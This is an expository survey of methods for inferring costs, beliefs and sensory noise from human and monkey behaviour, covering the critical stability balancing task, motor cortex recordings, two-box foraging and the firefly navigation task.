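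The algorithm used to solve the agent's control problem can also introduce errors. Schultheis and colleagues used Todorov's 2005 algorithm, which handles noise in movement, in the senses and in the estimation process. Damiani, Anzai and colleagues found that its derivation assumes the agent's estimates are unbiased, which is not true in general, and proposed an improved algorithm in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise* (2024). If the solver computes the wrong gains for a given cost, the search will select a wrong cost that offsets the error. Tests on simulated data will not reveal this if the same solver generated the data.

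### Arms, pendulums and acting to see better

A cursor on a screen has nearly linear dynamics, but an arm does not, because the effect of a torque at the shoulder depends on how far the elbow is bent. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) handle systems like the arm by approximating their dynamics as linear at each point along the movement.

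For a pendulum, gravity's pull is proportional to the sine of its angle. The tangent to the sine curve at 60 degrees is wrong by about 1% at 70 degrees, but at 120 degrees it gives 1.39 when the true value is 0.87. The approximation is good as long as the agent's actual and believed positions stay near the angle the experimenter chose for the tangent.

An agent that plans a movement this way has to guess a path, linearise around it, compute the best controller, and repeat with the resulting path until it stops changing. The experimenter already has the path the agent took and can skip most of this work, so Straub and colleagues linearise around the recording. One pass backwards through the movement gives the control gains, and one pass forwards gives the filter and the likelihood. The recording does not include the agent's commands, such as muscle torques, so they first estimate the commands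 that best explain how each recorded state led to the next. They use these estimates only to choose where to linearise. The method also allows for an agent that chooses its actions partly at random, like a softmax agent.

They tested it on simulated agents in four tasks. In one, a two-joint arm reached for targets, and in another, a walker steered towards a goal using noisy observations of its distance and direction. The other two were standard control problems, a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. For each task, they simulated agents with 100 sets of parameters and estimated the costs of action and final velocity, the motor noise and the sensory noise. They compared the method with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that doesn't model what the agent senses.

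| Task | Typical relative error | Typical relative error of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a goal | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An error of 0.11 means the estimate was off by 11%. The new method was clearly better in every task, but errors of 31% and 41% are large for simulated agents that fit the model's assumptions. Errors that large would matter to a researcher comparing two people.

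In these four tasks, poor senses mainly add noise to what the agent does. Poor senses can also give an agent a reason to seek better information. In a simulation called the light-dark task, an agent has to reach a target in a room with one light source, and it senses its own position with an error proportional to its distance from the light. With the parameters that Straub and colleagues used, the error is 0.6 metres at 3 metres from the light and 0.1 metres at half a metre. The agent does best to walk towards the light first, to get a better estimate of its own position, and then head for the target.

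This detour could be mistaken for a liking for the light, so Straub and colleagues included a possible cost for being away from the light and set it to zero in the simulated agent. Their method correctly estimated that cost as close to zero and identified poor vision as the cause of the detour. The comparison method also identified the target, but because it had no model of the agent's senses, it could account for the detour only as a preference for the bright side of the room.

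The model's agent chooses where to go using its best guess of its position, and ignores how uncertain that guess is. An animal that looks for light only when it is unsure of its position would behave differently. An experimenter could separate the two explanations without a model by lighting the whole room evenly, since an agent that went to the light only for information would then go straight to the target.

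People also act in order to see, and researchers have measured how costly they find these actions. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people watched two places for a brief event that could happen at either. With practice, they looked longer at the place where events were shorter and so easier to miss. They got better at detecting events in the hard conditions but slightly worse in the easy ones, which looks like poor learning. A model with a fixed cost for each eye movement explained both results. People behaved as if each gaze shift had a cost equal to about 1.55% in the probability of detecting an event, and with that cost the model predicted their learning curves with no further parameters. On this account, they accepted slightly worse performance in the easy conditions to avoid the effort of looking back and forth.

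### Trade-offs that remain

Expectations about where targets tend to be can also be mistaken for costs. Suppose a person's bean bag throws usually land short of distant targets. The person may expect targets to be closer than they are, or may dislike throwing hard. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, studied this ambiguity in tasks with a single action per trial. When both the expectation and the cost were unknown, they were strongly correlated in the posterior, so a wide range of combinations of the two fitted the throws about equally well. Fixing either one at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

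Varying visibility also helps to separate expectation from effort here, because people rely more on their expectations when they see poorly, whereas their dislike of effort should stay the same. In a simulation, 45 trials at each of two levels of visual noise separated the two much better than 90 trials at one level. The method requires either the expectation or the cost to stay fixed across levels, and the tracking data for the least visible blob suggest that the cost may change.

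The method is also fast. Computing the best action for one set of parameters can be slow when costs are not quadratic, and sampling requires thousands of these calculations. Instead, a neural network is trained once, in about ten minutes, to give the best action for any parameters and sensory input. The statistical model then uses the network to predict the person's actions, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples from 60 trials takes about ten seconds. This makes it practical to compare many cost functions. For one person who had to produce a given force, different cost functions led to very different conclusions about what that person expected. For another person, who slid a virtual puck towards a target, the data could not determine which cost function was best.

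Straub and Rothkopf could treat the cursor's dynamics as known because the experimenters had programmed them, but the dynamics of a neural circuit are usually unknown. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the dynamics and the cost together from noisy recordings of the state. When the controller runs indefinitely, the same ambiguity arises as in the trailer example. A deadline again helps, as do partial recordings of the control signal. However, the method assumes that the controller has perfect information about its own state, so it cannot yet separate perception from cost.

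Likelihood searches for nonlinear systems may settle on parameters that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) turns the search into a convex problem, where this cannot happen. With enough data and computation, the inferred cost makes the observed behaviour optimal. But the method requires a record of the agent's actions as well as its states, and it assumes that the agent acts on the true state. The paper also leaves open when the cost is unique. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) takes up the problem for noisy observations.

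Rothkopf and Hayhoe note that, as of October 2025, nobody had studied extended natural tasks, such as walking over rough ground, with methods that infer both perception and cost. A walker's gaze, footing and route would each have its own costs and uncertainties, and the experimenter would control none of them.

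## Balancing an unstable cursor: two control objectives in humans and monkeys

In the tracking experiments, researchers could compare a person's inferred visual noise with a conventional measurement, but they had no such comparison for the inferred effort cost. One way to check an inferred cost is to tell people what to minimise and see whether the method recovers the instruction. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues did this with an unstable cursor in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* (2024). They then applied the method to two monkeys, which could not follow such an instruction or report what they were trying to do.

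### The critical stability task

A person moves one hand from side to side to keep a cursor on a screen. Let x be the cursor's distance to the right of the centre and p the hand's distance to the right of its starting point. The computer moves the cursor at a velocity of

dx/dt = λ(x + p)

where λ is now a fixed number that sets the difficulty, not a price on effort. The cursor starts at the centre, and the person succeeds if it stays within 10 cm of the centre for six seconds. The screen does not show where the hand is.

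To hold the cursor still, the hand has to mirror its position. If the cursor is 2 cm to the right, the hand must be 2 cm to the left. With λ = 3 and the hand only 1.8 cm to the left, the cursor drifts further right at 0.6 cm per second. With the hand 2.2 cm to the left, it moves back towards the centre at the same speed.

A larger λ leaves less time to correct mistakes. If the hand stays at its starting point, a cursor that is 1 mm off centre reaches the edge in 3.1 seconds when λ is 1.5 and in 0.7 seconds when λ is 7. A larger λ also narrows the range of correction sizes that work. Suppose the hand mirrors the cursor's position from 0.2 seconds earlier, multiplied by a gain. The cursor escapes if the gain is below 1 and swings more and more widely if the gain is too large. When λ is 3, any gain between 1 and 2 keeps the cursor under control. When λ is 4.5, the gain has to be between 1 and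 1.17, and once λ reaches 5, no gain works.

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak introduced this *critical stability task* in 1966 for research on how people control machines. *The Critical Stability Task* (Quick, Mischel and colleagues, 2018) adapted it for monkeys, because monkeys can perform most laboratory movement tasks with little sensory feedback. Two monkeys learned to balance the cursor by sight or from vibrations alone. They did better by sight, and they changed their strategy as the task became harder. The researchers measure skill by the *critical value* of λ, the value at which a subject succeeds on half the trials.

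We can infer little about the objective from success alone, because very different cursor movements can satisfy the rule. In one successful trial with λ = 3, the cursor swings 2 cm to either side of the centre and completes a cycle every two seconds. In another with the same λ, it drifts steadily to the right at 1 cm per second and is still on the screen when time runs out. The table gives root-mean-square (RMS) values, a kind of average that gives more weight to large values.

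| | Swinging cursor | Drifting cursor |
|---|---|---|
| RMS distance from the centre | 1.4 cm | 3.5 cm |
| RMS speed | 4.4 cm per second | 1 cm per second |
| RMS hand position divided by RMS cursor position | 1.45 | 0.92 |

A person trying to minimise squared distance from the centre should prefer the swinging trial, which is six times better on that measure, while someone trying to minimise squared speed should prefer the drifting trial, which is about 20 times better on that one.

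### Two simulated controllers

Sadeghi and colleagues noticed both patterns in their recordings and proposed that they come from different objectives. Under *position control*, the subject tries to keep the cursor at the centre. Under *velocity control*, the subject tries to keep it still, wherever it is.

They built an optimal feedback controller that moves a 1 kg hand through a simple muscle, with noise in its movements and senses and a sensory delay of 50 milliseconds. For position control, they put a large weight on the cursor's squared position and none on any other state variable. For velocity control, they put the weight on its squared velocity instead. Both cost matrices are diagonal, so the comparison leaves out terms in the product of position and velocity. The weight on effort was the same in both cases. They took the noise levels from earlier studies and adjusted the weights until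 the model succeeded about as often as people did.

They then simulated 500 trials at each level of difficulty, with λ from 1.5 to 7. The two controllers succeeded about equally often. Both also reproduced the main trends in the real data. As λ rose, the hand mirrored the cursor more closely, followed it with a shorter lag and moved less relative to it. (In one of the monkeys, known as Monkey J, the relative size of the hand's movement did not fall.)

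The lag can shorten when the task is harder even if subjects react no faster. The plant's equation can be rearranged as p = (dx/dt)/λ − x, so the cursor's movement and λ together determine the hand's movement. If the cursor makes the same two-second swing at λ = 7 as at λ = 3, the lag falls from 0.26 to 0.13 seconds, and the hand's swing shrinks from 45% to 10% larger than the cursor's. An early version of the paper attributed the shorter lag to greater attention, but Sadeghi and colleagues removed the claim after a reviewer objected that the model produced the same trend without attention.

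The simulations did differ in ways that could identify the objective. At most levels of difficulty, position control produced a longer lag between the cursor's movements and the hand's, and larger hand movements relative to the cursor's. The hand has to go past the mirror position to bring the cursor back, but only has to reach that position to stop the cursor. Velocity control let the cursor drift, so its average position over a trial predicted its final position well. Under position control, the two were almost unrelated.

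### Telling people what to minimise

Sadeghi and colleagues tested these predictions with 18 students in three groups of six. They told one group to keep the cursor at the centre at all times, another to keep it still anywhere on the screen, and the third only to avoid failing. Everyone practised on three consecutive days, and on each day λ rose in steps until the person almost always failed.

The two instructed groups had similar success rates, and their behaviour differed in the directions the model predicted. The last column of the table converts the reported test statistics into effect sizes, measured in standard deviations across people within a group.

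| Measure | Group with the higher value | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lag from cursor to hand | Keep it centred | 2.2 standard deviations |
| Size of hand movement relative to cursor movement | Keep it centred | 3.0 |
| Correlation between average position and average velocity | Keep it still | 2.3 |
| Slope of RMS velocity against RMS position across trials | Keep it centred | 3.7 |

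The correlation in the third row measures drift. Every trial starts at the centre, so a trial's average velocity is its final position divided by six seconds.

These are large differences, even for such small groups, and few studies in the field have a known instruction to check their inferences against. But some of the agreement was almost guaranteed, because RMS position and RMS velocity measure the two quantities people were told to keep small. The slope would probably have differed under almost any theory of how people follow instructions. The relative size of the hand's movement follows closely from the same two numbers, because the plant links the hand's movement to the cursor's. The model's prediction about the lag is less obvious, so it is better evidence for the model.

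### Classifying single trials

To infer the objective on individual trials, Sadeghi and colleagues trained a classifier on the RMS position and RMS velocity of the cursor in 2,250 simulated trials for each objective. The classifier gives the probability that the subject was using position control on a new trial. They labelled a trial "position" if this probability was above 95%, "velocity" if it was below 5%, and "uncertain" otherwise. On 2,500 other simulated trials, the classifier misclassified 6.2% of position-control trials as velocity control and 5.5% of velocity-control trials as position control.

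Although the classifier had not been trained on human data, it labelled most trials in each instructed group correctly, and its average probability for each person favoured the objective they had been instructed to pursue. Its results were less clear for some people, and one reviewer noted that it split some participants' trials almost evenly between the two objectives.

Sadeghi and colleagues then applied the classifier to subjects whose objectives they did not know. Of the six people who had been given no strategy, one appeared to use mostly velocity control and another mostly position control. Monkey I seemed to prefer velocity control and Monkey J position control. The classifier also found examples of both objectives within the same subject, which suggested that people and monkeys might switch objectives from one trial to the next.

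The average probability does not distinguish a subject who used position control on half of the trials and velocity control on the other half from one who did something in between on every trial. Both would have an average near 50%.

The error rates also matter more when a subject strongly prefers one objective. Suppose a monkey uses velocity control on 90 trials out of 100 and position control on the other ten. At the error rates found in the simulations, the classifier would label about five of the velocity-control trials "position", along with at most nine or so of the position-control trials. At least a third of the trials labelled "position" would therefore be mislabelled. This is a problem because the study's main purpose was to sort trials so that researchers could look for differences in brain activity between the two objectives.

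### One controller or two

The reviewers mainly objected that the two objectives came from the model's design rather than the data. One of them estimated that more than a third of trials might lie between the patterns expected under position and velocity control, which makes switching less plausible. In their reply, Sadeghi and colleagues agreed that subjects might minimise a mixture of the two costs. They explained that they had studied the extremes first to find out what was distinctive about each.

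In the reviews of the first version, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), another reviewer tried to reproduce the data without any change of objective. The reviewer simulated a person who only tries to mirror the cursor. Because people cannot see their hand, the reviewer let the gain of the simulated hand movements vary slightly, between 1 and 1.05, and also added a little noise. In some trials the simulated cursor oscillated around the centre and in others it drifted slowly away, as in the real data. The reviewer concluded that a single policy was the simpler explanation.

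Sadeghi and colleagues answered that changing the cost in their model also works by changing the gains. A simplified version of the task shows how closely the two descriptions are related. If we ignore delays, noise and the mass of the hand, the person can give the cursor any velocity by putting the hand in the right place. Suppose that the person minimises

x² + μ(dx/dt)²

added up over time, where μ sets the price of velocity relative to position. This is the lane example with different labels, so the best velocity is −x/√μ. To produce it, the hand has to mirror the cursor with a gain of

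1 + 1/(λ√μ)

Pure velocity control corresponds to an infinite μ and a gain of exactly 1. With λ = 4, a gain of 1.05 corresponds to μ = 25 and a gain of 1.5 to μ = 0.25. At a single level of difficulty, every gain above 1 is optimal for some mixture of the two costs, so we couldn't use any recording to distinguish a change of gain from a change of objective. Small errors in the measured gain can also cause large errors in the inferred objective. An observer who measures a gain of 1.00 when the true value is 1.05 will conclude that the person doesn't care about position at all.

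Changing the difficulty can distinguish the two accounts. A person with μ = 0.25 should lower their gain from 2 to 1.5 when λ doubles from 2 to 4, while someone who mirrors the cursor out of habit would keep the same gain. In the full model, the best gains also depend on λ, and Sadeghi and colleagues report that the gain on cursor position changes in opposite directions under the two objectives as the task gets harder. They argue that the advantage of their approach is that one fixed cost predicts the gains at every level of difficulty. This is a good argument, but it would be stronger if they had estimated each person's gains at each level and compared them with the predictions.

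They also checked whether something other than the objective could explain the differences between the instructed groups. They raised the penalty on effort up to a hundredfold, varied the sensory delay between 30 and 70 milliseconds, and changed the motor noise by 10% in either direction. Delay and noise affected how often the model succeeded, but none of the changes turned one pattern into the other. This convinced one reviewer that effort, noise and delay could not account for the range of behaviour. The objection about gain remains, because none of these simulations let the gain vary from trial to trial within a single controller.

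A third possibility is that subjects care only about keeping the cursor on the screen, not about its position or velocity for their own sake. The task's rules and the monkeys' rewards penalise only leaving the screen, so a cost function that matched them exactly would be zero everywhere on the screen and very high beyond it. A subject with this cost function might ignore slow drift near the centre and correct firmly near the edge. This would look like velocity control on trials where the cursor stayed near the centre and position control on trials where it approached the edge. Sadeghi and colleagues found the idea interesting but hard to test with their methods, which require a quadratic cost.

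### Moving the cursor to find out

Reviewers suggested several ways to get more from the existing data. The first version of the paper labelled trials at thresholds of 70% and 30%, and Sadeghi and colleagues adopted the stricter ones in response to a reviewer. They also tried other measures, such as how long the cursor's position stays correlated with its earlier values, but the two objectives overlapped about as much on these as on the original measures.

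The reviewers also asked for trials in which the computer disturbs the cursor, which would be a version of Powers's test for the controlled variable. If the cursor jumps 2 cm to the right at the start of a trial with λ = 3, and the hand takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the cursor will have reached 3.6 cm by then. Someone controlling position should bring it back to the centre, while someone controlling velocity should stop it at about 3.6 cm or a little beyond and leave it there.

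Sadeghi and colleagues simulated jumps of random size, typically about 1 cm, which made the two objectives much easier to tell apart. With the jumps, average position and average velocity were positively correlated under one objective and negatively correlated under the other. The team left the experiment itself for future work. The journal's editors judged the paper's evidence mostly solid but wanted further validation of the labels for uninstructed subjects.

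One reviewer pointed to a precedent for such an experiment in eye-movement research. In 1961, Rashbass set the position of a visual target against its velocity, for example by making it jump one way and then glide the other. The direction in which the eyes first move shows whether the position error or the velocity error has more influence. An equivalent experiment with the balancing task would displace the cursor in one direction while giving it a push in the other.

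A person with a mixed objective would bring the cursor back slowly, at a rate that depends on μ. Disturbances should therefore make it possible to estimate μ for each subject, which would be more useful than sorting trials into two classes. If the estimates for one subject formed two separate clusters, that would be evidence of switching between objectives.

### Strategies in motor cortex

Sadeghi and colleagues hoped that their labels would help researchers find neural activity related to each objective. They did not analyse any neural data, but they suggested looking first at motor cortex just before a trial, when its activity already depends on the upcoming movement. A grant listed on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan to record from visual, somatosensory and motor cortex while monkeys perform the balancing task.

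The closest available evidence comes from a different task. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded from two other monkeys that pressed on a fixed handle. Their force set the height of a Pac-Man icon, which had to intercept a line of dots scrolling across the screen. Intercepting the dots required about a dozen patterns of force, including steady presses, slow ramps and fast oscillations.

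The monkeys seemed to use different strategies for slow and fast patterns. When the force had to change slowly, they corrected errors steadily over about 300 milliseconds, as a feedback controller would. When it had to change quickly, an error would disappear and then return later in the pattern, as if the monkey were playing back a slightly inaccurate learned template. Amematsro and colleagues fitted each pattern with a model in which the change in force depends on recent errors, recent changes in force and a template. Feedback was enough to explain the slow patterns, but explaining the fast ones also required the template.

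They then compared the activity of 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other across the patterns. A monkey's recorded neural activity at any moment can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron's firing rate, and each pattern of force has an average location in this space. Amematsro and colleagues tried to predict the distances between these locations from three things: how much the average forces differed, whether the force was rising or falling, and how poorly the model fitted to one pattern predicted behaviour in the other, which measures how different the two control policies were. The difference in control policy was the best predictor. Together the three accounted for 81% of the variance in the distances in one monkey and 69% in the other. In the spinal motor neurons that drive the muscles, only force mattered.

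Fast and slow patterns also require different movements, so strategy and movement were partly confounded. To separate them, a second experiment turned the screen upside down, so that pressing harder moved the icon down. The dots were inverted too, which meant the monkeys had to produce nearly the same force as before but correct errors in the opposite direction. After long practice, they could switch between the two versions from trial to trial. The neural activity traced similar shapes in both versions, but in different places and partly different dimensions. The colour of the dots also differed between versions, but Amematsro and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result.

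In a further test with one monkey, they gradually changed the relationship between force and height until the same height required 67% more force. The monkey adjusted almost at once. Its neural activity changed much less than it had between the normal and inverted versions, even though the force changed far more.

These results are good evidence that motor cortex activity depends on the control policy as well as on the movement. They are much weaker evidence about objectives, because the monkeys' reward depended on intercepting the dots in every version of the task. The same goal was therefore compatible with widely separated patterns of activity. If position-control and velocity-control trials turned out to have separate patterns of motor cortex activity, that would not show that the monkey had changed its objective, because it might have found two ways of keeping the cursor on the screen.

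Neural recordings could still help distinguish switching from a single controller. If a monkey switches between two policies, its neural activity might fall into two separate groups, as in the normal and inverted versions of the force task. If its gain varies slightly from trial to trial, the activity should shift gradually, as it did when the icon needed more force. The comparison is imperfect because the monkeys learned the inverted task over a long period, whereas people in the balancing task could adopt either strategy when told to. To learn about the objective, researchers would also have to vary λ and test whether a single cost function predicts how the monkey's policy changes.

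## Foraging and navigation: inferring beliefs along with rewards

The people and monkeys who balanced a cursor could see it throughout. An animal looking for food often can't see whether there is any, so its choices depend on what it believes as well as on what it wants. If it keeps checking an empty feeding place, it may value food highly, find checking easy, or overestimate how quickly food returns.

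*Inverse rational control* estimates an animal's beliefs and rewards together. It assumes that the animal chooses the best actions for the task it thinks it faces, which may differ from the task the experimenter set. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, defines "rational" as optimal for the wrong model in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. The driver who has not noticed the crosswind is rational in this sense. The researchers build a family of artificial agents, each optimal for a different world, and give every agent the animal's task. They then attribute to the animal the beliefs and preferences of the agent that behaves most like it.

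### Two boxes of food

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) developed the method for a task with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, where the animal cannot see it. Each box displays one of five colours, and redder colours are more likely when the box contains food. In the paper's simulation, the reddest colour is about five times as likely with food as without, so an animal that was 50% sure a box had food should become about 84% sure after seeing it. The middle colour is equally likely either way, so it should leave the belief unchanged.

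The animal can wait, walk, or press a button to open the box it is standing at. The boxes are two steps apart. If food is worth 1, pressing the button reduces the reward by 0.3 and each step of walking reduces it by 0.2. Resting at the midpoint gives a "grooming" reward of 0.2. Pressing delivers any food in the box, after which the animal knows that the box is empty.

Let b be the animal's belief that a box contains food. If food appears in an empty box with probability γ per time step and disappears from a full one with probability ε, then, before the animal takes the colour into account, its belief at the next step is

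(1 − ε)b + γ(1 − b)

The γ and ε in this formula are the values the animal believes. For the first box, Wu and colleagues set the true values to 0.15 and 0.05 but gave their simulated animal 0.2 and 0.1, so it thought that food came and went faster than it really did. If we ignore the colours, its belief after opening the box would develop as follows.

| Steps since opening the box | True probability of food | Animal's belief |
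|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% |
| 4 | 44% | 51% |
| Very many | 75% | 67% |

Suppose the animal presses as soon as the food it expects is worth more than the effort. If the effort is 0.3, it will press after two steps, when its belief reaches 34%. But an animal that knew the true rates and found pressing easier, with an effort of 0.2, would also press after two steps. At the second box, the true rates are 0.1 and 0.04, while the simulated animal believes they are 0.15 and 0.08, and both animals would press after three steps. An observer who knew only these waiting times could not tell whether an animal had false beliefs about the food or found pressing easier.

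The optimal policy is more complicated than this rule, because the animal must also consider what it could gain by waiting another step or visiting the other box. The policy also depends on the colours, so the observer can compare the two explanations in many more situations. Inverse rational control uses all of these situations at once.

### The algorithm

Wu and colleagues assume that the animal knows the structure of the task but may be wrong about its parameters. The unknowns are the rates at which food comes and goes, how informative the colours are, the penalties for pressing and walking, the value of resting, and how randomly the animal chooses. The algorithm estimates them in four steps.

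1. Choose trial values for all the unknowns.
2. Solve the animal's POMDP for those values. The belief about each box can be any number from 0 to 1, so the experimenter divides this range into bins and works out how each action and colour would move the belief from one bin to another. Working backwards from future rewards then gives the value of every action for every combination of beliefs and location. A softmax rule turns these values into probabilities of action.
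3. Run through the recording and calculate the probability of the animal's actions, averaging over the beliefs it might have held at each moment.
4. Adjust the trial values in the direction that makes the recording more probable, and repeat from the second step until the values stop changing.

The third step has to average over beliefs even though the experimenter sees the same colours as the animal. Wu and colleagues let the belief drift a little at random between neighbouring bins, since an animal is unlikely to track its own uncertainty perfectly. The experimenter therefore has only a probability distribution over the animal's belief, which is itself a probability.

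Suppose that the recording so far leaves two possibilities. The animal's belief that there is food is 30% with probability 0.6, and 60% with probability 0.4. Suppose also that pressing is worth b − 0.3 more than waiting, and that the softmax rule has the randomness, or *temperature*, of 0.2 that Wu and colleagues used. An animal with a belief of 30% would be indifferent and press half the time, while one with a belief of 60% would press 82% of the time. If the animal presses, the probability of that action under the trial values is

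0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.63

The press is also evidence that the animal was fairly confident, so the probability that its belief was 60% rises from 0.4 to 0.52. The experimenter carries this updated distribution forward to the next step. Later actions also provide evidence about earlier beliefs, so the experimenter then makes a second pass, backwards through the recording, to revise the earlier estimates.

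This procedure is a version of *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities (here, beliefs) and improving the parameters given those estimates. Each round makes the recording at least as probable under the model as before, but the search may not find the best parameter values overall.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,000 time steps from their simulated animal. The estimated parameters were close to the true ones, and the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the animal's actual beliefs. The remaining errors were systematic. In the estimated model, food appeared faster and lasted longer than the animal believed, and an overestimated cost of pressing the button compensated for this. The waiting-time example showed the same trade-off. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with the estimated parameters, it chose each action about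 as often as the first, spent similar amounts of time at each location and left similar gaps between presses. A good match on these measures therefore does not show that the estimated beliefs and costs are exactly right.

### Steering to a vanished firefly

Dividing beliefs into bins works for two boxes but quickly becomes impractical for movement. In the *firefly task*, a person or monkey steers through a virtual world towards a target that flashes and disappears. The ground's flickering texture gives a sense of speed but provides no landmarks. The subject earns a reward by stopping close enough to the target, so it must keep track of how far it has gone and in which direction.

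The relevant state has five variables: two for position, one for heading, one for movement speed and one for turning speed. Describing a Gaussian belief about them takes 20 numbers, five for the means and 15 for the variances and covariances. A grid with ten values for each number would have 10²⁰ cells.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, replaced the grid with two approximations. The first is an *extended Kalman filter*, which keeps the belief Gaussian and treats the dynamics as linear around the current best guess. If the subject is unsure of its heading by about 10 degrees, the filter adds about 17 cm of uncertainty about its sideways position for every metre it moves, and records that errors in heading and position are likely to go together. Tests with a more flexible filter indicated that the approximation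 was reasonable for this task.

The second approximation replaces the table of values with two neural networks. One, the *critic*, estimates how much future reward each action will bring, given the current belief. The other, the *actor*, learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. Both networks also take the parameters of the agent's internal model and rewards as inputs. Kwon and colleagues drew new parameters for every training episode, so the actor learned good policies for a range of parameter values. The networks need training only once, like the one that Straub, Niehues and colleagues used for single actions, and the actor then responds to any candidate parameters almost immediately.

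The experimenter has less information than in the two-box task, because the noise in the subject's senses is hidden. Kwon and colleagues start with a guess at the parameters and generate 50 sequences of what the subject might have sensed, consistent with its recorded movements. For each sequence, the filter gives the beliefs the subject would have formed, and the actor gives the actions it should have taken. The algorithm changes the parameters to make the recorded actions and the sampled sensations jointly more probable, then draws new sequences and repeats.

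In an earlier version under the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) used only the most probable sensation at each moment. This is faster, but it in effect assumes that the subject's senses were accurate on every trial. If a misleading glimpse makes the subject turn the wrong way, the algorithm has to attribute the turn to something else.

A mistaken internal model can look like an odd preference in this task too. Suppose the firefly is 4 metres ahead and pushing the joystick moves the subject at 2 metres per second. If the subject thinks its speed is 1.8 metres per second, and has no other information, it will think it has arrived after 2.2 seconds and stop 44 cm past the target. An observer who assumed the subject knew its speed would have to conclude that it liked to stop beyond the firefly.

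Daptardar and colleagues first tested a one-dimensional version with no sensory feedback and only three actions: left, right and stop. They inferred how far the agent thought each action moved it (the gain) and how uncertain it thought its movements were. The true values almost always lay within the 95% confidence intervals. In the two-dimensional task, the method also recovered two gains and a noise level, and the inferred beliefs closely followed the agent's own. All these parameters belonged to the internal model, so the tests did not show that the method could separate beliefs from rewards.

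Kwon and colleagues used 500 simulated trials, each with about 5 to 15 time points, which is a realistic amount of data for a monkey. Their estimates of the agent's parameters closely matched the true ones. With fewer trials, the likelihood surface was rougher and its peak was further from the true parameters.

These tests show that the search works when the agent belongs to the assumed family, but they don't test whether animals do. As with Todorov's 2005 algorithm, errors in the solution could also go unnoticed in the 2019 tests, because Daptardar and colleagues used the same policies to generate and interpret the behaviour. They warn that the best-fitting agent is rational by construction, whatever the animal is doing. The method would also assign beliefs and costs to an animal that pressed a button every third step out of habit.

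Pitkow acknowledges the difficulty in the interview. He defines behaviour as irrational when nobody can find a reason for it, but researchers may just not have found the right one. Alternatively, he says, the brain may be a "big bag of tricks". A test like Berniker and colleagues' virtual cliff could help to choose between these accounts, because a habit should stay the same when the food supply changes, while a rational animal should adjust once it has learned about the change.

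### Matching inferred beliefs to neural activity

Neuroscientists can also look for the inferred beliefs in the brain. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) tried this first in a simulated brain. According to a talk by Pitkow, they trained an artificial neural network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour alone, and then searched for those beliefs in the activity of its units.

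They divided the problem into *encoding* (how neural activity represents a belief), *recoding* (how that activity changes as the belief is updated) and *decoding* (how the activity leads to an action). In the two-box example, the experimenter would first fit a readout, a formula that turns the activity of all the units into an estimate of the belief about a box. If the network had the false beliefs in the earlier example, the readout should fall to zero when the box opens and then rise to 20%, 34% and 44%, whereas the true probabilities are 15%, 27% and 37%. To test recoding, the experimenter would check whether the rule inferred from behaviour predicts each value of the readout from the previous value and the new colour. To test decoding, they would check whether the readout predicts when the network will press the button.

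The recoding test is the most demanding of the three. After a box opens, the belief rises steadily with time, so units that tracked only elapsed time would match it fairly well. Colours help to rule this out, because the reddest colour should raise a belief of 50% by 34 percentage points but a belief of 90% by only 8, and a timer would produce neither change. Rice University's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* quotes Pitkow as saying that confidence in the method should come from finding that modelled thoughts and their neural representations change in parallel.

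Wu, Kwon and colleagues report that their method recovered the simulated agents' internal models and rewards, along with the dynamics of the neural activity that represented the task. This is an encouraging test of the whole chain from behaviour to neural activity, but the conditions were favourable because the experimenters could record every unit and the network had been trained on that task. With a real brain, they would record only a small fraction of the neurons, most of which also do other things. They would also need what Pitkow calls a *linking hypothesis* about how neurons represent a belief. Neurons might represent it as a probability, the logarithm of a probability, or a series of samples, and a readout designed for one of these could miss another.

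The brain might not represent the belief separately. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* found that a network can perform optimally with incomplete information without computing beliefs explicitly. It also notes that beliefs have the advantage of being sufficient for any task in the same environment. An animal that looks for water when thirsty and food when hungry could use the same beliefs for both, instead of learning a separate representation for each. If so, researchers may be more likely to find explicit beliefs in animals that have to pursue several goals than in animals trained on one.

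### People and monkeys

In the 2021 interview, Pitkow said the group was applying inverse rational control to worms, mice, monkeys and humans, but that it was too early to compare species because each had a different task. Much of what researchers know about beliefs in real foraging and navigation comes from other methods.

*A dynamic Bayesian observer model reveals origins of bias in visual path integration* (Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues, 2018) reported that people generally travelled too far in the firefly task. They might overshoot because their running total of the distance covered decays, or because they expect to be moving slowly and so underestimate their speed. A model that maximised expected reward explained the behaviour better with the second assumption. Like inverse rational control, this explanation attributes an error to a mistaken belief held by an otherwise rational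 person, but the study did not also estimate the person's rewards.

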